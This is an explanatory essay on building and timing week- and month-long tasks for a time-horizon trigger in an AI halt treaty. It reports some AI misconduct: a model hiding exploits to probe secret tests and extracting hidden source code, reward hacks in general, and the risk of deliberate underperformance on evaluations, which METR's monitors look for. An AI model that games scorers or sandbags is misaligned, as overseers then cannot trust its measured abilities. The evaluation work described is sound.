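# Building and Maintaining Week- and Month-Long Test Tasks for an International AI Halt Agreement

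## Task horizons, and why a halt agreement would need tasks lasting weeks

A time horizon is a measure of what an AI system can do, expressed in hours of human work. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published values for many leading models.

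Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would use task horizons as a trigger. Governments would halt the training of more capable systems once existing ones could complete tasks that take people weeks or months. The measure is appealing because ministers can understand "it can do a month of a programmer's work" more easily than a benchmark percentage. But METR calculates horizons from a task suite, a fixed set of test tasks, and such suites contain few tasks longer than a day. Some people would build the long tasks and pay people to complete them while being timed. Others would estimate long horizons from cheaper evidence, and some think a halt shouldn't depend on tests of this kind at all.

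### From timed people to a number of hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that METR still broadly follows. It uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to thirty seconds. Ninety-seven, mainly from a collection called HCAST, take one minute to thirty hours. The other seven are from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster on graphics chips.

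Skilled people then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, called human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. Failed attempts are left out of this calculation. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers had no baseline for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

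Each model made about eight attempts at each task, and a scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, marked every one as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the chance that the model completes it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit estimates β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2.

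The horizon is therefore one point on a curve, and a model will sometimes fail shorter tasks and complete longer ones. Epoch AI's data page *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure as based on the longest task a model can complete, which is too loose. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 in natural logarithms. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks, 31% of 40-hour tasks and 12% of tasks lasting a working month of 167 hours.

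That 12% is an extrapolation, but it matters to anyone drafting a trigger, because a government worried about what one successful month-long project could do may not want to wait for 50%. It also can't assume that repeated tries would make up the difference. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

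Time horizon estimates depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the test results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the logistic form is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Two states could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the agreed limit.

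### Human hours and machine hours

A 16-hour time horizon means that an AI agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, however long the agent takes. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. If an agent were five times faster, it would finish a month-long task in about 33 hours.

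Testing a model on month-long tasks wouldn't take a month per attempt, which is mildly good news for a halt agreement. METR makes six runs per task, and its staff then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the scorer without doing the work. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks. The human baseline would take longest, because a person needs the full 167 hours to do a month-long task.

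Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. By a long task it means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. So a week-long task needs a week's worth of connected work, which is much harder to invent than a set of short problems.

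### Where the tasks run out

METR's original suite had few long tasks. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR noted that most of the tasks took contractors eight hours or less, that frontier models could already do many of them, and that it was building longer ones. In January 2026 it released a new version with 228 tasks. The number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had human baselines, compared with six in the old suite. For the other 26, experts estimated the length or METR inferred it from records such as test runs.

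None of the tasks runs longer than 30 hours, so the suite does not cover even a 40-hour working week, the shortest length anyone proposes for a halt.

Within weeks of the release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated. A suite is saturated when models solve so much of it that it can no longer place an upper bound on their ability. Estimating where a model's success rate falls below 50% requires tasks that it mostly fails. If a model solves nearly all the short tasks and most of the 20-hour ones, the data barely constrain where its success rate crosses 50%, so a horizon of 25 hours and one of 60 fit about equally well.

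METR's published intervals widened accordingly. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the January suite gave a horizon of 5.3 hours with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5 to 66, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 was probably the figure before METR fixed a modelling mistake in March 2026, a fix that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.)

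On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its tracker and gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. A model that could do a long day's work and one that could do a month's might both have been reported as "at least 16 hours", and a treaty trigger would have to tell them apart.

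### The lengths at stake, and how far away they are

The most commonly mentioned horizon is one month. Kwa and colleagues defined a working month as 167 hours and, extending the trend they had measured, expected AI systems' horizons to pass it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They chose it as a forecasting milestone and did not claim that systems become dangerous at that point, although they introduced the subject with fears that AI systems could develop weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves beyond human control.

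The other length with some support is a year. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research and then improving very fast. According to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario's chart for the fast version of events had AI completing software tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. The group later revised its dates. In November 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", as Mother Jones quoted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, a sympathetic reader, was less confident in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under one half.

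Horizons have grown exponentially, so the table gives the distance in doublings. It counts from both 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's January suite could measure reliably, and 30 hours, the length of the suite's longest tasks. The last column assumes one doubling every four months, roughly the recent pace.

| Length | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Doublings from 30 hours | Months from 16 hours |
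|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 40 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Working month | 167 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 14 |
| Working year | about 2,000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 28 |

At this rate, a model at 16 hours in May 2026 would have successors at a week by the autumn and at a month by the summer of 2027. Models may already have reached a week. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution. If it holds, models would reach a working month two doublings after Astra, or a little over seven months later.

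A yes-or-no trigger doesn't require a full measurement of a model's time horizon. To decide whether the horizon has passed a month, a treaty body could give the model many tasks about a month long and check whether it solves more than half. It would also need shorter and longer tasks to estimate how close a model is to the limit, which governments would presumably want to know before they had to stop. In both cases, the tasks must exist before models reach a month-long horizon.

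No agreement in force appears to use a time horizon as its trigger. The closest the United States has to an agreement on pace is the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies promised to establish safety standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a different measure for the industry, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, measured after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed the disclosure but objected that this measure leaves out everything that later training adds. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they are almost three years apart. Time horizons do reflect later training, which is one reason to use them despite their faults.

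### What "treaty-grade" would ask of a suite

METR built its suite to inform researchers, who can work with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide for a government that has to shut down its own companies' training runs based on the result, particularly if it suspects that a rival was involved in the test. A treaty-grade suite is one whose results would be accepted as grounds for halting training by states that distrust each other. Such a suite would have to meet four demands, and today's suites fall short on each.

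A halt agreement would need accurate estimates of how long its tasks take people. The halt would come too early if a "month-long" task really takes a week, and too late if it takes three months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, which is reassuring about the trend. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another shifted them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With that error, a trigger set at one month could really be anywhere from 73 to 384 hours of work. If horizons double every four months, the halt could come nearly five months too early or too late.

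A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's internal coding work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer a month could therefore take an insider one to four working days.

The tasks would also have to resemble the work that a halt is meant to prevent. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR describes them as much cleaner than real jobs. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the difference matters a great deal. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded without human help on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. These rates suggest a horizon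 far shorter than the working week that the secondhand reports give for METR's tasks. After adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous assignments and broken tools, Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees in practice. In METR's newest results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A government reluctant to halt would cite these results, while one that feared runaway AI research would reply that checkable coding work is most of what it fears.

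Secrecy is a harder problem, because it protects the test but gives other states less reason to trust the results. If tasks or their solutions get into a model's training data (contamination), the model may pass by recall, so a suite needs held-out tasks that developers never see. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private and, for openly available models, uses only hosting services that retain no data. American researchers may be content to trust METR on the private tasks, but a rival state would be asked to halt a highly valuable industry based on results from tasks it isn't allowed to read. Testing that state's models would also mean running the secret tasks on them, quite possibly on its own computers, which could expose the tasks.

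The difficulty appeared on a small scale in November 2026, between parties on good terms. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there had roughly doubled in pace. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, which, Mother Jones reported, left outsiders mostly unable to judge how convincing it was.

Finally, somebody would have to keep replacing the tasks as models learn to solve them. The January 2026 suite was close to saturation almost as soon as METR released it. Replacing tasks can also change the measurements. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between METR's two versions of the suite with no change in the model. New tasks would be slow to prepare, too. At the recent pace, horizons double every four months or less, and a 167-hour task takes one person about a month of full-time work. METR would then want several more people to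 succeed at the same task, and about half of human attempts at its existing tasks of a minute or longer fail.

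## The case for building long tasks and timing people on them

If a halt depends on whether AI systems can do a month of human work, the most direct test is to time people on month-long tasks and then give the systems the same tasks. METR already does this with tasks of up to about a day.

### Why time people at all

David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, made the case for long, human-timed tasks in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Most benchmarks get harder by asking questions that fewer people can answer. Models have nearly saturated one such benchmark, GPQA, a set of roughly doctoral-level science questions that Rein worked on, and they also solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet in Rein's words they are "kind of idiots still", and they often fail at errands slightly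 harder than booking a flight.

Timing is meant to measure what those exams miss. METR times people who already have the relevant skills, which removes most of the effect of expertise. The result is closer to a measure of how many steps a job needs, or what Rein loosely calls agency. Filan worried that this hides real differences in difficulty. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, though the equation is surely harder. Rein thought this was a fair point, but said it was close to the purpose of the measure. Other benchmarks already cover expertise, and models have turned out to be very good at it. Measuring agency seems the right choice for a halt agreement, because the fear is of systems that can complete a whole project, and a hard exam with short questions can't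 show whether they can.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts very different tests on one scale, from the language benchmarks of the 2010s, which took a few seconds per question, to current programming tasks, which take hours. Any benchmark could be added if its makers recorded how long the questions take people, which is a good reason for all of them to do so. Rein had been "extremely skeptical" that plotting such numbers over time would show anything regular, since progress seemed to depend on the decisions of a few companies and on who got which chips. He changed his mind because the trend was so steady.

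Without long tasks, estimates at the top of the scale are guesswork. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that nobody could say whether the jump was real or an artifact of having too few hard tasks. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote at the time. Harder tasks would settle the question in a way that refitting the curve would not.

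Rein also told Filan that he would start to worry at a horizon of 40 hours, which is beyond the longest task in METR's January suite. At that point, he said, it seems at least plausible that a company could give AI systems a week's work and speed up its own research quite a bit. He called this a heuristic, and he was less confident in it after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% and the programmers misjudged the effect.

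### The people behind HCAST and RE-Bench

HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, contains 189 tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. The 2025 paper that introduced it (Rein et al.) reports 563 human baselines totaling more than 1,500 hours, by skilled people working under the same conditions as the AI agents. That is about three attempts per task and 2.7 hours per attempt.

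According to the 2024 RE-Bench paper, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, or about ten attempts per problem and 568 hours in all. In one problem, the expert receives a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) and has to work out how to repair them. Solving it takes some intuition about how such networks behave and several rounds of experiments.

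Long tasks already have fewer baselines, Rein told Filan, because they need more specialized people, who cost more and fail more often. For example, one of HCAST's harder tasks asks for a hash collision, two different inputs that a modified version of the old MD5 algorithm turns into the same output. Rein believed that METR had only an estimated duration for it, not a baseline. These problems would presumably get worse with length, and an attempt at a month-long task would last about sixty times as long as the average HCAST attempt.

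### Making one month-long task

In 2025 Rein considered creating tasks the most expensive and difficult part of the process, ahead of paying people to attempt them. A builder can invent a task from scratch or adapt a job someone has already done. Success on a real job gives more confidence that the result will hold outside the test, and the parts of a finished month-long project fit together in a way that is hard to invent. A company's records may also show roughly how long the job took. But the original engineer had colleagues, passwords, internal documents and years of habit, and the builder has to copy all of these into the test or find substitutes.

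Competitions are another source of long tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A contest like this has an unambiguous score, and strong competitors can usually find some further improvement, so they can work on it for a long time. However, years of winning entries are public, so a person or model being tested could draw on them.

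Rein said that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do in the first place, whereas METR's tasks tell people what to do. One of his colleagues wouldn't call any of the tasks messy, partly because a program scores them all. Some tidiness is unavoidable, because two people given vague instructions will build different things and their times will not be comparable. A person on a month-long project would normally ask a manager dozens of questions, so the task builder must either answer them in advance or appoint someone to answer them, under the same rules for people and for models.

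The environment is the computer system where the work happens, including its files, software, network access and any graphics chips. People and models need identical copies of it. METR's January 2026 suite runs on Inspect, which METR (2026) describes as a widely adopted open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Open-source software is useful for a treaty because another country's institute could run the same tasks and check the code line by line. An environment for month-long tasks also has to save its state every night, survive crashes and stay frozen while the software outside it changes.

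Running models on the tasks also costs money. At the time of the interview, METR allowed them around 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and Rein estimated that running a model on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge. If the allowance grew in proportion to task length, at about a million tokens per human hour, one run at a month-long task would use 167 million tokens. The models' share of the total cost would stay small if they remained that much cheaper than people, though Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive for models as well.

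The next step is writing the scorer. Hidden tests work for much of software engineering, which is one reason METR's tasks come from there. Writing a program that can judge whether a short story is good is much harder. RE-Bench's problems have no natural end point, only better and worse results, and Rein described eight hours as the time engineers need to do "decently well". Somebody has to decide what result counts as a pass before anyone starts. Changing that threshold affects how long the task takes people and how often models pass, so the parties to a treaty would need to negotiate it.

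Scorers also have to withstand models that try to exploit them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on which runs METR flagged and how it counted them. A month-long task would probably give a model many more chances to submit work and probe the tests. The parties would need to agree beforehand whether to count a run with cheating as a failure or exclude it, because the choice could determine whether a model falls above or below the limit.

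Quality checks come before any paid attempt and continue afterwards. An instruction that contradicts the scorer, or a missing file, might waste an afternoon on a short task and three weeks on a long one. It seems sensible to have someone who didn't write the task complete it once as a dry run, even though that takes another working month. Once models start their attempts, reviewers have to read what the models did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improved automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. In a halt agreement, deliberate underperformance would matter at least as much as cheating, since a state that wanted to keep training would benefit from a low score.

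### Recruiting people, timing them and counting failures

METR looks for people who would plausibly do the task in their ordinary work. Rein said a random person would take a very long time on most of these tasks, and the result would be uninteresting. METR's staff match people to tasks by hand and sometimes get it wrong.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the sample of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased, because METR drew so heavily on its own peers. The objection has some force, since friends of a Berkeley research group may well be faster than the typical professional programmer. If they are, METR's estimates of task length are too short, and so are its estimates of the horizons of the models that pass those tasks. More money would help. An international body could recruit through engineering firms in several countries and publish how it chose people, which would be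 much harder for METR on a nonprofit's budget.

Longer tasks shrink the pool further. Few good engineers can leave their jobs for a month to work on a problem that nobody needs solved, and those who can may not be typical. They would also have to work without AI help, or their times would reflect that help, and a month without AI tools would be a lot to ask of a working programmer in 2027. METR has already run into this problem in its study of programmer productivity. The same progress report says some developers declined to take part, or held back particular pieces of work, because they expected AI to speed up the work.

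A month-long task is harder to time than an afternoon's task because the clock can't simply run from start to finish while people sleep, fall ill and think about the problem outside working hours. The simplest rule is to count logged working hours and require a fairly full week, so that nobody spreads 167 hours over half a year and forgets the early parts.

Rein defends METR's practice of leaving failed attempts out of a task's length because a success is solid evidence that someone can do the task in that time, while a failure may have little to do with the task. The person may never have used some essential tool, or the infrastructure may have broken, and some people get bored. METR's bonuses for success make this worse, because although they encourage effort, they also give people a reason to drop a difficult task early for one they are more likely to finish. On a month-long task, that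 reason would be strong for anyone who had doubts on the third day. One remedy would be to bar people who quit from other tasks for the rest of the month, although this would put some candidates off.

Leaving out people who fail can considerably lower the estimate of how long a task takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that six people attempt a task. Three finish, after 120, 160 and 240 hours, and three give up, after 200, 250 and 300. The geometric mean of the finishers' times is 166 hours, almost exactly a working month. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that Rein mentioned as an alternative, treats the people who gave up as needing longer than they spent. Two of the six have finished by 160 hours, which leaves 4/6 unfinished. One person gives up at 200 hours, so three are still working when one of them finishes at 240 hours. The estimated share still unfinished is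 then 4/6 × 2/3, or 44%. That is the first time it falls below half, so the estimated median is 240 hours, or about six working weeks.

Rein thought METR would need more attempts per task to use this information well. ErnestScribbler tried to include it anyway and found that counting failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would cross any fixed limit one to two months earlier than METR's figures imply.

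### What a suite would cost

If a treaty body wants 20 tasks with six attempts at each, it needs 120 attempts. At $150 an hour, the wages are 120 × hours per attempt × $150. The last column of the table shows how much models' horizons would grow during a single full-time attempt, again assuming they double every 3.6 months.

| Task length | Hours per attempt | Total hours | Wages | Growth in horizons during one attempt |
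|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 40 | 4,800 | $0.72 million | 5% |
| Working month | 167 | 20,040 | $3.0 million | 21% |
| Working year | 2,000 | 240,000 | $36 million | tenfold |

The rate of $150 an hour fits what little METR has said about its spending. Rein recalled, without being sure, that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. At $150 an hour, 1,500 hours come to $225,000. But $150 an hour is $300,000 a year, and good machine-learning researchers can earn considerably more. At $500 an hour, the month-long suite would cost $10 million in wages.

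The plan also assumes that enough people succeed. About half of METR's existing attempts did, so six attempts should give about three usable times per task. If only a quarter of attempts at month-long tasks succeeded, six attempts would typically give one or two times, with an 18% chance of none. Three or four of the 20 tasks would then have no measured length. Getting three successes per task would take twelve attempts each and double the wages to $6 million, or somewhat less if the failures came early.

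Nobody has published what it costs to build a month-long task. If one engineer spent three months on each task at the same hourly rate, building 20 would cost $1.5 million, and a dry run of every task would add $0.5 million. The month-long suite would then cost about $5 million with six attempts per task, or $8 million with twelve. Three months per task may be too low an estimate, since Rein found that even short tasks cost more to create than to baseline.

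Twenty tasks may also be too few. A model with a horizon of exactly one month should solve ten of 20 month-long tasks on average, but it could easily solve eight or thirteen by chance. If the treaty required 15 successes for a halt, a model exactly at the one-month limit would trigger one only about 2% of the time. However, on the curve that fits METR's data, a model averages 15 out of 20 only when its horizon reaches about 3.6 months, which at the recent pace of progress is more than six months after it passes the limit. With 40 tasks, the equivalent threshold is 27 successes, which a model averages at a horizon of about 2.3 months. Doubling the number of tasks would therefore bring the halt forward by about two months, but it would also double most of the cost. Alternatively, the parties could require only a bare majority of successes and accept that they might sometimes halt because a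 model got lucky.

Experts and time look scarcer than money. To finish the baselines in one month, the organizers would need 120 suitable people at once. If they found only 30, each person would do four different tasks in turn, and the work would take four months, long enough for models' horizons to more than double. METR already struggles to keep up with new models, even though its tasks are much shorter. It says on its results page that, because of "limited capacity", it may measure new models late or skip some releases.

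A suite of month-long tasks started in December 2026 would need about three months of building, a month of dry runs and a month of timing, so it couldn't be ready before May 2027. If the second-hand reports are right that GPT-6 Astra reached tasks a working week long in September 2026, the best models would reach month-long tasks in about April 2027. The timing is similarly close for year-long tasks. Models would reach tasks a working year long about 20 months after Astra's release, in the spring of 2028. Six months of building and a year of timing, also started in December 2026 and with no dry run, would finish in June 2028. More money could hire more builders but couldn't shorten the year of timing, which is an argument for starting the longest tasks first.

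### What METR added in November 2026

METR began to extend its suite in this direction with the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. Besides the much longer tasks, the update adds more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Some of these concern the automation of AI research and require judgment, such as choosing which arguments are good. Progress is still exponential on the older kind of task, where a program can check the answer.

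The headline doubling time in Faisal's second-hand account is 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the roughly four months in METR's earlier plot. Over a year, though, time horizons would grow tenfold at the new rate and eightfold at the old one. Both figures describe progress on checkable work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said the field needs much more work before anyone fully understands what models can do.

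For supporters of direct timing, the update is only a partial success. The new tasks are hard enough for models to fail, so METR can again estimate horizons that had exceeded its scale. But the lengths of the longest tasks are at least partly estimated rather than timed. METR knows more about timing people than any other group, and it evidently did not think it practical to have several people complete every long task before publishing. This is evidence that a small nonprofit cannot carry out the full method in a few months, though a treaty body with more money and lead time might.

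### The reply on cost

Rein told Filan that paying people to baseline tasks of weeks or months "gets pretty expensive". He said METR's continued use of time horizons would depend largely on whether it could afford to keep estimating them.

He was speaking for an organization funded by donations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) told donors that each of its three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. One suite of month-long tasks would use all of one workstream's $5 million, and the wages alone for year-long tasks would be seven times as much. Governments spend on a larger scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year. A set of year-long tasks would be a one-time cost of less than a tenth of that.

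The expense also spreads over many tests, because the body pays to time people on each task only once and can reuse those times for every new model. On METR's usual curve, a model solves about 20% of month-long tasks when its horizon is a fifth of a month and about 80% when its horizon is five months. The suite is useful to examiners between those points, and models take almost 17 months to cross the gap if their horizons double every 3.6 months. The $3 million in wages then comes to under $200,000 a month, if the tasks stay secret for that long.

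The strongest argument for paying to build long tasks and time people on them is the damage a mistimed halt would do. Halting several months too early would idle some of the most valuable companies in the world, and halting several months too late could allow the kind of system the agreement exists to prevent. A government that expects to lose billions from a mistaken halt has good reason to pay a few million for a better measurement, whatever result it hopes for.

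## The case for estimating long horizons by cheaper means

Rein, who made the case for timing people, also helped build a test that relies on estimates for its longest tasks. He is one of MirrorCode's three authors. MirrorCode is a set of 25 software projects that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR and presented in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that an engineer without AI help would need weeks to months for the hardest projects.

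Testing a model on a month-long task is fairly cheap. Most of the cost of a timed suite comes from measuring how long each task takes people. Cheaper methods take the human time from existing records, replace it with another measure such as money, or test models on shorter tasks and extrapolate to longer ones.

### Rebuilding what already exists

In a MirrorCode task, the model has to write a working copy of an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the model can run the original with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example inputs, but no internet access. The scorer compares the copy with the original on hundreds or thousands of test inputs, about a third of which the model has never seen. The copy passes only if every output matches exactly.

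Having a model copy an existing program avoids some of the work of building a long task from scratch. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one or answer questions about it. It also supplies the correct answers for scoring, and its existence shows that the task is possible, which is a main purpose of a dry run. Epoch AI scores each copy on a separate system where the original is absent, so the model can't pass by calling it. When testers told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current version.

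The most detailed result concerns gotree, a toolkit for analyzing evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer would need two to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 hours, or about half a working month to four months. At the recent pace, horizons take 11 months to grow that much, doubling about three times. Averaging over many programs in a suite would partly cancel estimates that are too high against those that are too low, but it would not correct a tendency to guess too high on every program.

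Accounts of MirrorCode differ on how much of it models have solved. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks and that every model failed on the largest ones. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the benchmark's makers as saying that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Apple's configuration language pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code. The difference probably comes from the pass mark. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an obscure case about date annotations. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect but doesn't count them as strictly solving the task, and a treaty that required a perfect score would also have recorded a failure.

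Tests that ask models to rebuild existing programs can mislead about both the models' ability and the time a human would need. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others that they did show signs of having memorized. It concludes that memorization may have helped but did not dominate the results. If a treaty body estimated a task's length from records of the original project, it would include the time the original developers spent deciding what the program should do, which someone rebuilding it skips. The tasks would then look longer than they are, and the halt would come too early.

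Published research can serve the same purpose. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* contains 19 tasks drawn from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The agent receives the training script behind one record, sometimes with hints, and must reproduce the improvement that led to the next. When METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, they recalled spending between five and 40 hours on each. Even for this well-documented contest, the estimates rely on memory and reach only about one working week.

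Inventing tasks by hand is slow, and researchers at Tencent and several universities have automated much of the rebuilding method. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes 77 tasks, 30 of which were made this way. The researchers start with working scientific or engineering software, such as a program that simulates how sound travels through a room, and run it under nine settings. The agent sees the results of six and has to write a program that also reproduces the other three. A reference solution must score full marks before a task enters the suite, and an AI model checks that the instructions match what the grader tests.

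This makes new tasks cheaply, but it doesn't measure how long they would take a person. Li and colleagues stop every run after three hours of agent time. GPT-6 Astra essentially solved 24 of the 30 rebuilding tasks, taking a median of 26 minutes. Opus 4.7 worked on gotree at six to 49 times the estimated human pace. At the same ratios, those 26 minutes would equal 2.5 to 21 hours of human work, and even the higher figure is well short of a working week.

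### Partial credit and longer runs

If a model fails every month-long task it tries, examiners learn only that its horizon is probably below a month. Partial credit would tell them how far it got. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the first version of the suite, divided each of 46 tasks into subtasks and scored them separately. The score for the whole task is a weighted average:

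R = Σ(w_k · r_k) / Σ w_k

Here r_k is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is its weight. Only 6.4% of runs reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.95, but another 62.8% earned some credit. In the second version, the 30 rebuilding tasks averaged 0.22 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit.

Graded scores on month-long tasks could give a halt agreement early warning, since they would probably rise well before the first complete success. This use assumes that a score of 65% means the model has done something like 65% of the work. But by default, subtasks are weighted equally, regardless of how long they take a person. Suppose a month-long project has nine subtasks that take a person one day each and a tenth that takes 12 days. A model that finishes the nine short ones scores 90%, though it has done only nine of the 21 days' work.

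The last part of a task does often seem to be the hard part. In the first version, runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 were nearly twice as common as passes. Governments would also negotiate over which score to use. One that wanted its companies to keep training would quote the 0.22, and one that wanted a halt would quote the 0.65.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) comes closer to week- and month-long tasks. It has 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games, and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. Human experts spent a recorded average of 57 hours per task, and the longest took 320 hours, nearly two working months. Agents can submit their work to a hidden judge during a run and use the feedback to improve it.

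Averaged over all the tasks, the models' scores rise with running time along a regular curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the model would eventually level off at, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 3 hours and β = 1, the model would score 48 after 12 hours and about 58 after 72. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of their runs and predicted the scores up to 12 hours with an error of less than one point out of 100. If this holds generally, examiners could stop many long runs about halfway through and save the computing costs of the rest.

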